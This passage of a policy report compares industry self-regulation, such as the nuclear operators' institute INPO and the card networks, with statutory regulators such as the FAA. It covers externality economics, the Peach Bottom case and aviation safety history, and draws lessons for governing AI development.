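# Self-regulation in banking and cybersecurity compared with public safety regulation, and what the record suggests for AI

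## What self-regulation and public regulation are, and how to compare them

Safety regulation consists of rules about how firms behave, checks on whether they comply, and penalties for those that do not. Governments do much of this work through agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine can be sold. Industries do some of it themselves. Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks wrote the security standard for shops that take card payments, and after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the companies that run American nuclear plants set up an institute to inspect the plants.

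Self-regulation is an old practice, and Hammond (2016), in *Double Deference in Administrative Law*, mentions medieval merchant guilds and the rice exchanges of seventeenth-century Japan. She traces the modern American form to the years after the 1929 stock market crash, when giving the industry a part in federal regulation made that regulation politically acceptable. The choice between self-regulation and public regulation has now come up again for AI. In September 2026, leaders of the main developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

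### The range of regimes

Most of the regulatory arrangements that matter here fall somewhere between government leaving a firm to its own discretion and government threatening it with sanctions. *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Coglianese and Mendelson, 2010) describes those two options as the conventional picture of regulation.

In voluntary self-regulation, firms write their own rules and can leave the scheme without legal penalty. Such self-regulation is a form of what McAllister (2014), in *Harnessing Private Regulation*, calls private regulation, in which private actors make, implement and enforce rules that serve public goals. Firms comply because of reputation, contracts and pressure from other members. *Beyond Training* (2026), which looks at companies that run AI models for customers, notes that a voluntary body can bind its members but not a provider that stays out or someone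 who adapts a model whose weights are public.

Some voluntary schemes have stronger sanctions than that. A card network can stop a shop from taking cards, and a browser maker can stop trusting a company that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity. A private gatekeeper's power to shut a firm out of its market is a market-access lever. *Governing AI Without Agencies* lists it, along with membership and certification, as a way for a private body to impose meaningful sanctions. A firm can legally leave such a scheme, but it may lose its business if it does.

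A supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body with compulsory membership, whose rules are legally binding and need a government agency's approval. Congress creates nearly all American SROs by statute. As Hammond describes them, an SRO admits and expels members, and since a firm must belong in order to trade, expulsion ends its business. The SRO files its rules with the agency, and a member it penalises can appeal to the agency and then to a court. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) regulates power companies under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Hammond distinguishes SROs from standards bodies, which cannot enforce the standards they write, though an agency may later turn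 those standards into law.

A statutory regulator is a public body with legal power to license, inspect, fine or stop firms. It may use delegated certification, letting a firm's own staff check compliance on its behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had authority to delegate since the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) describes a 1960s scheme to cut delays by letting the engineers of approved repair stations certify modifications to aircraft. Today an aircraft manufacturer may approve changes to its own designs, overseen by a team of FAA engineers and inspectors, according to the agency's *Delegated Organizations* page. The FAA calls delegation "a privilege, not a right" in its guidance to companies and keeps the power to suspend or end it.

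The table places the main cases on this range. The nuclear row includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which is the statutory regulator, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the operators founded.

| Case and regime | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes | Who can stop a firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical makers' safety programme (voluntary) | Trade association | The firm, later also outside auditors | Trade association | Nobody within the programme |
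| Payment cards (voluntary, with a market-access lever) | Card networks | The firm or an assessor it hires | Card networks and banks | Card networks |
| Website certificates (voluntary, with a market-access lever) | Browser makers and certificate issuers | Auditors whom the issuers hire | Browser makers | Browser makers |
| Brokers (SRO) | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA | FINRA, with appeal to the SEC | FINRA and the SEC |
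| Power grid (SRO) | NERC, with FERC approval | NERC and regional bodies | NERC and FERC | FERC can order compliance |
| Aircraft design (statutory, with delegated certification) | FAA | Manufacturer's authorised staff, under FAA oversight | FAA | FAA |
| Nuclear plants (statutory, with an industry body) | NRC; INPO adds its own standards | NRC and INPO | NRC; INPO through its ratings | NRC |
| Bank capital (statutory, with banks' own risk models) | Public supervisors | The bank, then its supervisor | Public supervisors | Public supervisors |
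| Offshore drilling (statutory) | Federal agency, often adopting industry standards | The operator and agency inspectors | Federal agency | Federal agency |
| Medicines (statutory) | FDA | The firm runs trials, the FDA reviews them | FDA | FDA |

In almost every row of the table, the firm or someone it pays does a good part of the checking, for medicines and aircraft as much as for payment cards. The regimes differ more in who can overrule that check and shut the firm down.

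### Why a firm may decline a worthwhile precaution

The economic case for outside control starts from the gap between what an accident costs a firm and what it costs society. Suppose a safety measure costs a firm $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost the firm $1 billion and society as a whole, including the firm, $10 billion. Cutting the risk by one percentage point therefore saves the firm an expected $10 million a year and society $100 million. After subtracting the cost of the measure, society would be $70 million a year better off, but the firm would be $20 million worse off, so it declines.

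The $9 billion loss borne by other people is an externality, a loss that a firm causes others but does not pay for. This can happen even if nobody at the firm is reckless or badly informed. With these numbers, the firm buys the measure only if its own loss would exceed $3 billion.

Courts could in principle close the gap by charging the firm for the full $10 billion. But a firm cannot pay more than it owns, and limited liability means its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If the firm is worth $2 billion, its expected saving is at most $20 million a year, however large the judgment, and it still declines. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

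In his model, x is what the firm spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss. The efficient level of care minimises x + p(x)L. If a firm's assets, y, are less than L, and it has no insurance, weighs only expected money and must pay for any harm it causes, it will minimise x + p(x)y instead. It therefore takes too little care, and if y is low enough it takes none. Insurance does little to solve this, because such firms have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on covering $70,000 that he would never have had to pay. A negligence rule reduces the problem, since a firm that took proper care owes nothing, but does not eliminate it.

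*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) argues that the choice between lawsuits and safety rules depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Firms often know their own hazards better than an agency does, which counts against outside rules, but losses too large for a firm to pay count in favour of them. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that neither tool alone brings risk to the right level and that using both is generally better.

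Other pressures can make companies even less careful. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists competition, the hope of a government bailout and overconfidence. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, expects several of these pressures to affect frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. He is less concerned about small risks and accidents caused by products, where market forces already give the seller a reason to be careful. The problem is worst for catastrophes that harm people who aren't customers.

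Industries do have their own reason to act. Suppose the accident in the example would also frighten customers enough to cost thirty rival firms $100 million each. The industry's loss is now $4 billion and the measure saves it $40 million a year, so the industry as a group wants the measure even though the firm does not. This is called shared fate, where one firm's accident costs every firm in the industry. Trout sees it in AI, where one company's equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the reputation of all. But if the measure cost $50 million a year, society would still gain $50 million a year from it, while the industry would lose $10 million. Even an industry that policed itself perfectly in its own interest would not adopt it.

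### What banks, airlines and plant operators actually do for themselves

Public authorities license banks, examine them and can close them, so describing banks as an industry that polices itself is close to backwards. It is also too simple to group them with security firms (the cybersecurity industry and the businesses that follow its standards) as self-regulated, in contrast to aviation and nuclear power. Banks regulated themselves in specific areas. Large banks calculated their own risk with internal models, and supervisors accepted the results for setting how much capital each bank had to hold. Panels of banks submitted the estimates behind Libor, a benchmark interest rate on which other people's loans depended. Brokers wrote and enforced rules of conduct through their self-regulatory organization (SRO).

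Even the public standards leave banks some choice. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Financial Stability Board, an international standard-setter, lets the most important banks choose the size of certain buffers against bankruptcy within a fixed range. Cybersecurity also relies partly on public bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, publishes one of the main frameworks.

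Aviation and nuclear regulators rely heavily on the industry. Private people and companies to whom the FAA had delegated work performed 90 percent of its certification activities when Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the system in 2004. Regulators also differ in how closely they oversee delegated work. After two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the GAO found that the FAA's oversight of a manufacturer's certification work did not extend to airplane design information, whereas officials of the European regulator said that theirs covered every aspect of the design. The FAA has since extended delegation to some certification of airmen, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2025).

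Hammond notes that the NRC encouraged nuclear plant operators to follow INPO's training standards but did not require them to. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that this encouragement did not satisfy the law.

Comparing specific tasks is therefore more useful than comparing whole industries. The questions are which tasks a regulator left to firms, what backstop existed in case the firms did them badly, and what happened.

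### Why the record is hard to read

Hazards differ between sectors. Murray (2025), in *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries*, observes that nuclear technology changes slowly while a trading floor can lose millions in seconds, and that cybersecurity has to deal with adversaries while many other fields deal with accidents and weather. He thinks AI combines fast change, adversaries, a very broad range of harms and damage to society at large, so no single industry fully matches it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that people disagree more about what a test of an AI system should measure than about a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard.

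Disasters are also rare, so one firm's clean record is weak evidence for comparing the two policies. The firm in the example has about an 82% chance of going twenty years without an accident if it takes the safety measure, and still has about a 67% chance if it doesn't.

Technology improves under any regime. Better engines, sensors and software reduce accidents whether or not the rules are good, and a regulator or a trade association can easily take credit for the decline.

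Strict rules also tend to appear in more dangerous sectors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American auditing regimes and found that public bodies were more involved where possible harm to third parties was high, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and checking was costly. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. A raw comparison of accidents across such sectors would make strict regulation look harmful, just as counting deaths by location would make hospitals look harmful. Stein and colleagues did not measure how effective the regimes were, so their findings do not show whether governments chose the right level of public involvement.

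Timing distorts the comparison in a similar way. Hammond finds that Congress tends to create SROs after crises. The 737 MAX crashes likewise led to a law under which the FAA appointed an expert panel to review Boeing's safety management, according to the agency's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office* page. An industry that has just had its worst year will probably have a better one next even without a new rule, so a rule passed at that point will seem to have worked. Slow rulemaking also makes a rule's effect harder to judge. Speakers at the workshops behind *Repurposing the Wheel* said that a federal workplace-safety rule can take 10 to 12 years, long enough for the industry to have changed before the rule arrives.

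Comparing firms within one industry, such as those that joined a programme and similar firms that did not, avoids some of these problems. But members and non-members may have differed before anyone joined, which is called a selection effect.

### Three positions and five questions

Kidd (2022), in *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections*, argues that markets, government regulation and industry self-regulation are all imperfect, and that industry, though it also lacks knowledge, knows more than government does. On this view, a flaw in one arrangement proves little without a comparison to the alternatives.

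One position is that industry should regulate itself, because firms understand their hazards best and all suffer when one of them fails. A rival position is that a public regulator should have the legal power to decide, because firms do not bear most of the harm from a disaster. Under a compromise, an industry body sets the rules and carries out inspections, and a government agency oversees it as a backstop, able to step in when self-regulation fails.

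Five disputed questions decide between them:

1. Do firms limit risks that fall mostly on other people? If they do, even without a regulator to force them, the externality argument loses much of its weight.
2. Do security rules that an industry writes for itself prevent breaches? Payment cards and web certificates test whether a market-access lever can do the work of a statute.
3. Do voluntary programmes improve the firms that join, or do they attract firms that were already better, or firms that want cover?
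4. Can anyone trust an examiner whom the examined firm pays? Each of the three positions relies on such examiners somewhere.
5. Do public regulators stay informed enough to judge a firm's work and independent enough to refuse it? The danger here is regulatory capture, the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

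## The case for industry policing itself: nuclear plant operators

The companies that run American nuclear plants offer perhaps the best evidence that an industry can police itself. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated, known as the Kemeny Commission, called for strict federal standards but also wanted the companies to "set and police" standards of their own. In December 1979, two months after that recommendation, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that operates a nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since.

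### What an industry body can do that a regulator can't

Supporters of self-regulation argue first that few people know how to run a reactor, and that most of them work for the companies. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It doubted that offshore regulators would ever match the industry's expertise, partly because agencies cannot match its salaries. INPO can match salaries in the nuclear industry because it sets its own pay by comparison with them. Members' dues cover most of its budget of about $110 million, according to the chapter that INPO contributed to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Employees on loan, mostly from the plants, make up about a third of its technical staff.

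A private body can also change its standards quickly, while federal rulemaking is usually much slower. When engineering problems caused an increase in significant events in 2014, INPO issued new recommendations to every plant, and by its own account engineering began to improve immediately. INPO's standards can also be stricter than a regulator's. The NRC checks whether a plant complies with federal rules, while INPO compares it with the best practice in the industry.

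An industry body can work across national borders more easily than a government regulator. An NRC inspector has no authority over a plant in Romania, but INPO runs the Atlanta centre of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which reviews plants in Romania, Canada, China, South Africa and elsewhere. American export controls, however, have recently limited what INPO shares abroad.

INPO also uses shame. Chief executives care what other chief executives think of them, and INPO built a procedure around this. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme relies on the same pressure.

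### Why fifty companies would force one another to spend

Suppose 50 companies each run one plant, and an accident at any of them would cost every company $200 million. A $30 million measure would cut one plant's lifetime chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. Buying the measure would save the plant's owner an expected $2 million, so the owner declines.

But the accident would cost the 50 companies $10 billion together, so the same measure saves the group $100 million. If all 50 companies buy it, the expected number of accidents across the industry falls from one to one half. Each company then pays $30 million and saves $100 million.

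When all 50 companies adopt the measure, each is $70 million better off than if none had, but any one of them could gain another $28 million by skipping it while the other 49 paid. Promises are therefore not enough, and the group needs inspections and some way to punish a company that cheats. Many measures are worth requiring even though no company would adopt them alone. A company acting alone would spend the $30 million only if doing so cut its own risk by 15 percentage points, while a cut of 0.3 points is enough to make the spending worthwhile for the group.

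In reality, the owner of the damaged plant would lose far more than the other owners, which narrows the gap but may not close it. The group's calculations still leave out the harm to outsiders.

Nuclear operators have good reason to believe that an accident at one plant harms them all. The National Commission blamed the reaction to Three Mile Island for halting the American industry's expansion for more than three decades. Camacho (2026) notes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan spurred Germany to phase out nuclear power. Devanney, an admirer of INPO, argues that American operators also realised after Three Mile Island that the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, had made them one another's insurers.

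### Inspections, grades and insurance

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. When the National Commission described the process, a team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and a third came from other companies for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing the report. On site, they watched operators handle simulated emergencies. The inspectors avoided checklists because INPO thought these would encourage plants to tick boxes.

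INPO has since added continuous monitoring between visits, and it now sends smaller teams to some inspections, sized according to the plant's performance. A station with three reactors can compare them on INPO's data platform, and its head office can compare the company's plants with the rest of the industry, as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

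The team's visit ends with a grade from 1, the best, to 5. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) traces the grades to a 1983 workshop for chief executives and defines a 5 as meaning that the plant's margin of safety has shrunk substantially. The chief executive first hears the grade in private. Then, at an annual conference, INPO's president meets with the chief executives alone and reads out every site's grade. Anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO announces only the 1s, and one former nuclear executive compared that recognition to winning an Academy Award.

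In 2010, about 40% of sites had an INPO rating of 1, 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or a 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

The public sees none of this. INPO officials defended the secrecy to the GAO, Congress's auditor, which reported their reasons in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). They expected publication to make staff less candid and companies defensive, so that plants would aim to meet requirements instead of exceeding them.

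INPO cannot fine a company or take away its licence. If a member ignores it, INPO's chief executive goes to the member's chief executive, then to its board, and can then suspend its membership. By 2007 INPO had never needed to suspend anyone. One reason is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the industry owns. NEIL charges lower premiums to sites with top grades. It also requires policyholders to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight, and when the National Commission reported, no company had ever tried to show equivalent oversight. Membership is voluntary in law, but NEIL comes close to being able to keep companies that don't join out of the market.

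However, NEIL insures damage to the plant and lost power, so its premiums reflect an accident's cost to the owner, not to the neighbours. Trout wants a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover AI developers and concentrate on catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known intervention came at Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems, including employees asleep on the job. In January 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman, John Everett, that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". *Peach Bottom chronology*, a history by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, puts the number of shortfalls at 431. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for errors by licensed operators, and a senior NRC official wrote to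 Everett about them.

Neither the letters nor the fine worked. On 24 March 1987 the NRC's regional office received information that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The sleeping had gone on for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. A week after the tip, the NRC ordered the company to shut the one reactor still running within 36 hours. The National Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting that order, but the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) traces it to the tip.

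INPO had more effect once the plant was closed. Pate called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and a panel of industry executives that INPO convened condemned the company's recovery plan as seriously flawed. Everett was still in charge in February 1988, when he signed the Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988). Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

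The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989, after changes at the company that the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* describes as radical. Other operators concluded that INPO had real power. But INPO had identified the trouble more than two years before the shutdown and could not make the company fix it. Executives lost their jobs over INPO's criticism only when the company also needed the NRC's permission to reopen.

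INPO has sometimes managed without such an order. Its president, Jim Ellis, testified in 2010 that in its first 15 years INPO had persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific safety problems (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*).

### How much safer the plants became

American plants now run far more reliably than they did in 1980. The table uses figures from INPO's 2007 report and its chapter of the 2026 national report.

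| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum | 63% | Above 91% | Above 93% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant per year | Six | None at most plants | Rose early in the year, after two record-low years |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | About seven times the 2007 level | One-seventh of the 1980s level | Near its lowest ever |

The 2024 output figure is a "capability factor", which leaves out losses beyond the plant managers' control, so it is not quite comparable with the earlier two. INPO also wants to halve "consequential events" caused by equipment, operations, maintenance and engineering from their 2021 level, and reports that this is proving difficult. The NRC also rates most plants highly, putting 90 of the 95 reactors it assessed for 2025 in its top category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025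 reactor report*.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to INPO. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare with members. INPO also began just after the industry's worst accident, when federal rules were tightening and operators were still learning how to run large reactors.

*Uranium Triangle* (2022) links safer plants to the end of the favourable treatment that regulators and politicians had given the industry since the 1950s. *After Three Mile Island*, in the magazine The Nation, credits tougher enforcement and protesters who taught themselves to find each plant's faults. But Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect on the plants and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. INPO therefore probably helped, but the improvement in the table doesn't measure how much.

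The table is also better evidence about reliability than about the risk of catastrophe. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Six a year would cost a plant $60 million, so operators had a strong financial reason of their own to prevent them. Fewer shutdowns make a plant safer, because each one puts demands on its safety systems. But the externality argument concerns rare catastrophes, and a plant can produce power steadily while the risk of a catastrophe builds up.

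In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that corrosion had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant for years without preventing the damage. INPO blamed a weak safety culture and had every American plant study the case.

### Rees's account and the regulator behind INPO

Joseph Rees gives the fullest defence of INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which argues that self-regulation in nuclear power was surprisingly successful and calls it "communitarian regulation". Before Three Mile Island, he writes, each utility behaved like an "independent barony". The accident showed the well-run companies that the badly run ones could ruin them, and they organised against that threat. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* notes that Rees sorts the Kemeny Commission's lessons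 into management involvement, shared norms, learning from experience and professionalism. INPO applies the idea of shared norms by specifying what each job at a plant requires of the person who holds it. On this view, peer pressure works because operators come to accept the standard as their own.

Critics answer that the NRC backed up the industry's self-policing. If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule and the company has not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. NRC inspectors at each plant also read INPO's reports. A chief executive who ignored his peers therefore risked action by the regulator as well as embarrassment, as Peach Bottom showed.

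Electric utilities have also tried self-regulation without that threat. When political opposition blocked rules on toxic coal ash, the Environmental Protection Agency backed off and the utilities relied on their own voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The National Commission treats this as a warning against self-policing without government. The comparison is imperfect because one ash spill does not threaten to close every coal plant, so the utilities lacked shared fate as well as a regulator.

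INPO's defenders can reply that the NRC was already regulating Three Mile Island when the reactor melted. Government regulation may be a necessary backstop, but it was not enough to prevent that accident. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The agency has long acted on that belief. According to the GAO, it carried out ten special team inspections of plant management in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar but more thorough work. In 1991, the GAO found no evidence that INPO's evaluations had replaced the NRC's routine inspections.

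This reliance may have left the public unaware of some safety problems. Over two years, the NRC decided about 12 times not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the plants in confidence. In a later study, the watchdog group Public Citizen compared secret INPO reports with public NRC ones and found problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. In the 1990s, INPO also accused NRC staff of interfering in plant management, and the agency's chairman asked for an internal investigation, the Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review* reported.

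Both public and private oversight came under strain in 2026. The NRC planned to reduce inspections, which Nieh justified by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture. Several start-ups with new reactor designs hesitated to join INPO. Camacho found that by April only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's supplier programme, though others said they might join. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. This supports the critics, because the company wants to see the public rules before it decides how much private oversight to accept.

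### What the nuclear model seems to need

The industry has to be small enough for peer pressure to work. In 2010 the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities fit in one room, and INPO now has 22 members. Offshore drilling companies range from global oil companies to independent drillers, and the National Commission thought this variety would make a similar body harder to create. Still, nuclear operators were far from united before 1979, so a bad enough scare may help unite an industry.

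For self-policing to work, good companies must expect to suffer enough from a bad company's accident that they will pay for its supervision. This incentive would weaken if the makers of small new reactors came to think that the public would not blame them for an accident at a large old one.

Industry self-policing requires measurable performance and rivals willing to share the measurements. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of known designs, and their output and shutdowns are easy to measure. Drilling rigs move between sites with different geology, and the head of the federal offshore agency warned the National Commission that oil companies might not want competitors' inspectors to see their technology.

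Finally, a company that ignores its peers must face a more serious penalty. Nuclear operators risked losing their insurance or being shut down by the NRC. William Reilly, who co-chaired the National Commission, wanted the same for oil. He told Reuters that a body like INPO could fill the gap in offshore safety if it were "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

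## The case for a regulator with legal powers: aviation and medicines

Executives at Peach Bottom lost their jobs over INPO's criticism only after the NRC had shut the reactor. People who favour a statutory regulator conclude that dangerous industries need a public body with that kind of power, especially industries that have no body like INPO. A trade body can expel a firm that ignores its rules, but the firm can usually keep trading, whereas a law binds firms whether or not they are members.

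A regulator can also require a company to hand over unfavourable test results and can seek its prosecution for hiding them, while a voluntary body sees only what its members agree to show it. A regulator can stop the sale of a product even when it is selling well. Rival companies are badly placed to do this because they may be selling something similar, and competitors who agree to keep a product off the market risk breaking antitrust law.

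Advocates add that rules help the industries they bind. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue that no field that matters greatly to the public has thrived without regulation, and aviation and medicines are two of their main examples. They also warn against waiting, citing the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is young, but by the time they are plain, it is too entrenched to change easily.

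### From the Air Commerce Act to the FAA

American aviation companies asked for federal regulation. In the 1920s their leaders believed that the airplane would not reach its full commercial potential without it, according to the FAA's account of its origins. President Coolidge signed the *Air Commerce Act* on 20 May 1926. It let the Secretary of Commerce license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. But it also gave him a duty "to foster air commerce", so the first aviation regulator had to promote aviation as well as regulate it.

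The first rules came out on 31 December 1926, with a $500 fine for anyone who failed to apply for a required licence. The new agency relied on outsiders from the start. In February 1927 it named 57 doctors to examine pilots, including the father of the agency's head, William MacCracken. MacCracken left in 1929. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the next year he chaired meetings on air mail routes at which most of the contracts went to three large airlines, and Congress later held him in contempt for refusing to testify about it.

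If the aviation companies had founded a club instead of asking for government regulation, it could not have made every pilot and aircraft owner in the country follow its rules, and it would have had to pay for its own navigation lights. The government paid for the lights instead, and finished lighting the transcontinental airway in January 1929. The industry's request is good evidence that firms can see a benefit in binding rules, although they were also asking for public money.

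Thirty years later, crowded skies had become the problem. On 30 June 1956 a TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7 collided at 21,000 feet over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other, and controllers were not keeping the planes apart. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* calls the accident a major factor in the agency's creation. The government also spent nearly $250 million modernising air traffic control, according to HistoryNet.

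Reform had begun before the crash. In February 1956, President Eisenhower had appointed Edward Curtis to plan new aviation facilities, and in May 1957 Curtis recommended an independent agency. *Air Law*, a law review note, reports that Congress acted only after two collisions between military and civilian aircraft in the spring of 1958. According to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, Eisenhower asked for a law on 13 June and signed the Federal Aviation Act ten weeks later. The accidents won support for a plan that officials already had. They also exposed a danger that airlines could not have dealt with themselves, because no airline association could give orders to the Air Force.

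### How aviation regulation works

A manufacturer with a new airliner first applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which covers the design. It agrees with the agency on how it will show that the design meets each rule, then does the analysis, ground tests and flight tests. FAA staff, or company staff with delegated authority, check the results. The manufacturer must show that more severe failures are less likely. FAA guidance limits the probability of a catastrophic failure to around one in a billion per flight hour.

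The manufacturer then needs a production certificate, which shows that its factory can build aircraft that match the approved design. Each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. Pilots and mechanics need licences, and pilots also need regular medical examinations. An airline can't operate until the FAA has reviewed its training and maintenance and granted it a certificate.

These permissions can lapse. If a defect appears in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive ordering every owner of that model to fix the defect or stop flying the aircraft. It can also ground a whole fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, though it acted later than most other regulators.

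The FAA requires airlines to report certain failures, such as engine fires, even when nobody is hurt, so that it can find defects. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites aviation's compulsory reporting and the sharing of reports between organisations as one model for overseeing AI. This would be hard to achieve with a voluntary scheme, because the airline with the most to hide would have the strongest reason not to report.

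A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA, since 1975. If the FAA alone investigated crashes, it would often be judging its own rules and approvals. The NTSB can't order changes, but it publishes its findings and recommendations, and the department must respond to them.

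Other countries have similar duties under an international treaty, but many neglect them, and nobody can compel a government to comply as the FAA can compel an airline. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that governments had completed only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as the treaty requires, and only 19% in Africa.

Near misses need different treatment because often only the crew knows about them. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

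The FAA set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend them. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The scheme works because NASA cannot punish anyone. INPO's defenders make a similar argument for keeping plant grades secret.

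### How much safer flying became

The table gives figures for American airlines from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9*.

| Year | Fatal accidents | Per 100 million aircraft-miles | Per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 17 | 1.504 | No data |
| 1965 | 9 | 0.586 | 0.192 |
| 1970 | 8 | 0.298 | 0.124 |
| 1980 | 1 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| 1990 | 6 | 0.121 | 0.049 |
| 2000 | 3 | 0.040 | 0.016 |
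| 2010 (preliminary) | 1 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

The number of fatal accidents varies widely from year to year, with one in 1980 and seven in 1985, but longer periods show the same improvement. The Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) reports 71 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2000 and 23 from 2001 to 2017. In January 2025, a regional jet collided with an Army helicopter near Washington, killing 67 people. Congress had acted in 1958 because of the same problem, keeping military and civilian aircraft apart.

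Estimates of the worldwide fatal accident rate for 2025 differ by source. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reports 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures, down from 0.27 in 2024, in *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, or about 0.21 per million. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives 0.09, but it covers only larger jets and leaves out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified its cause. IATA's steadier five-year averages improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

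### Rules, jets, radar and training

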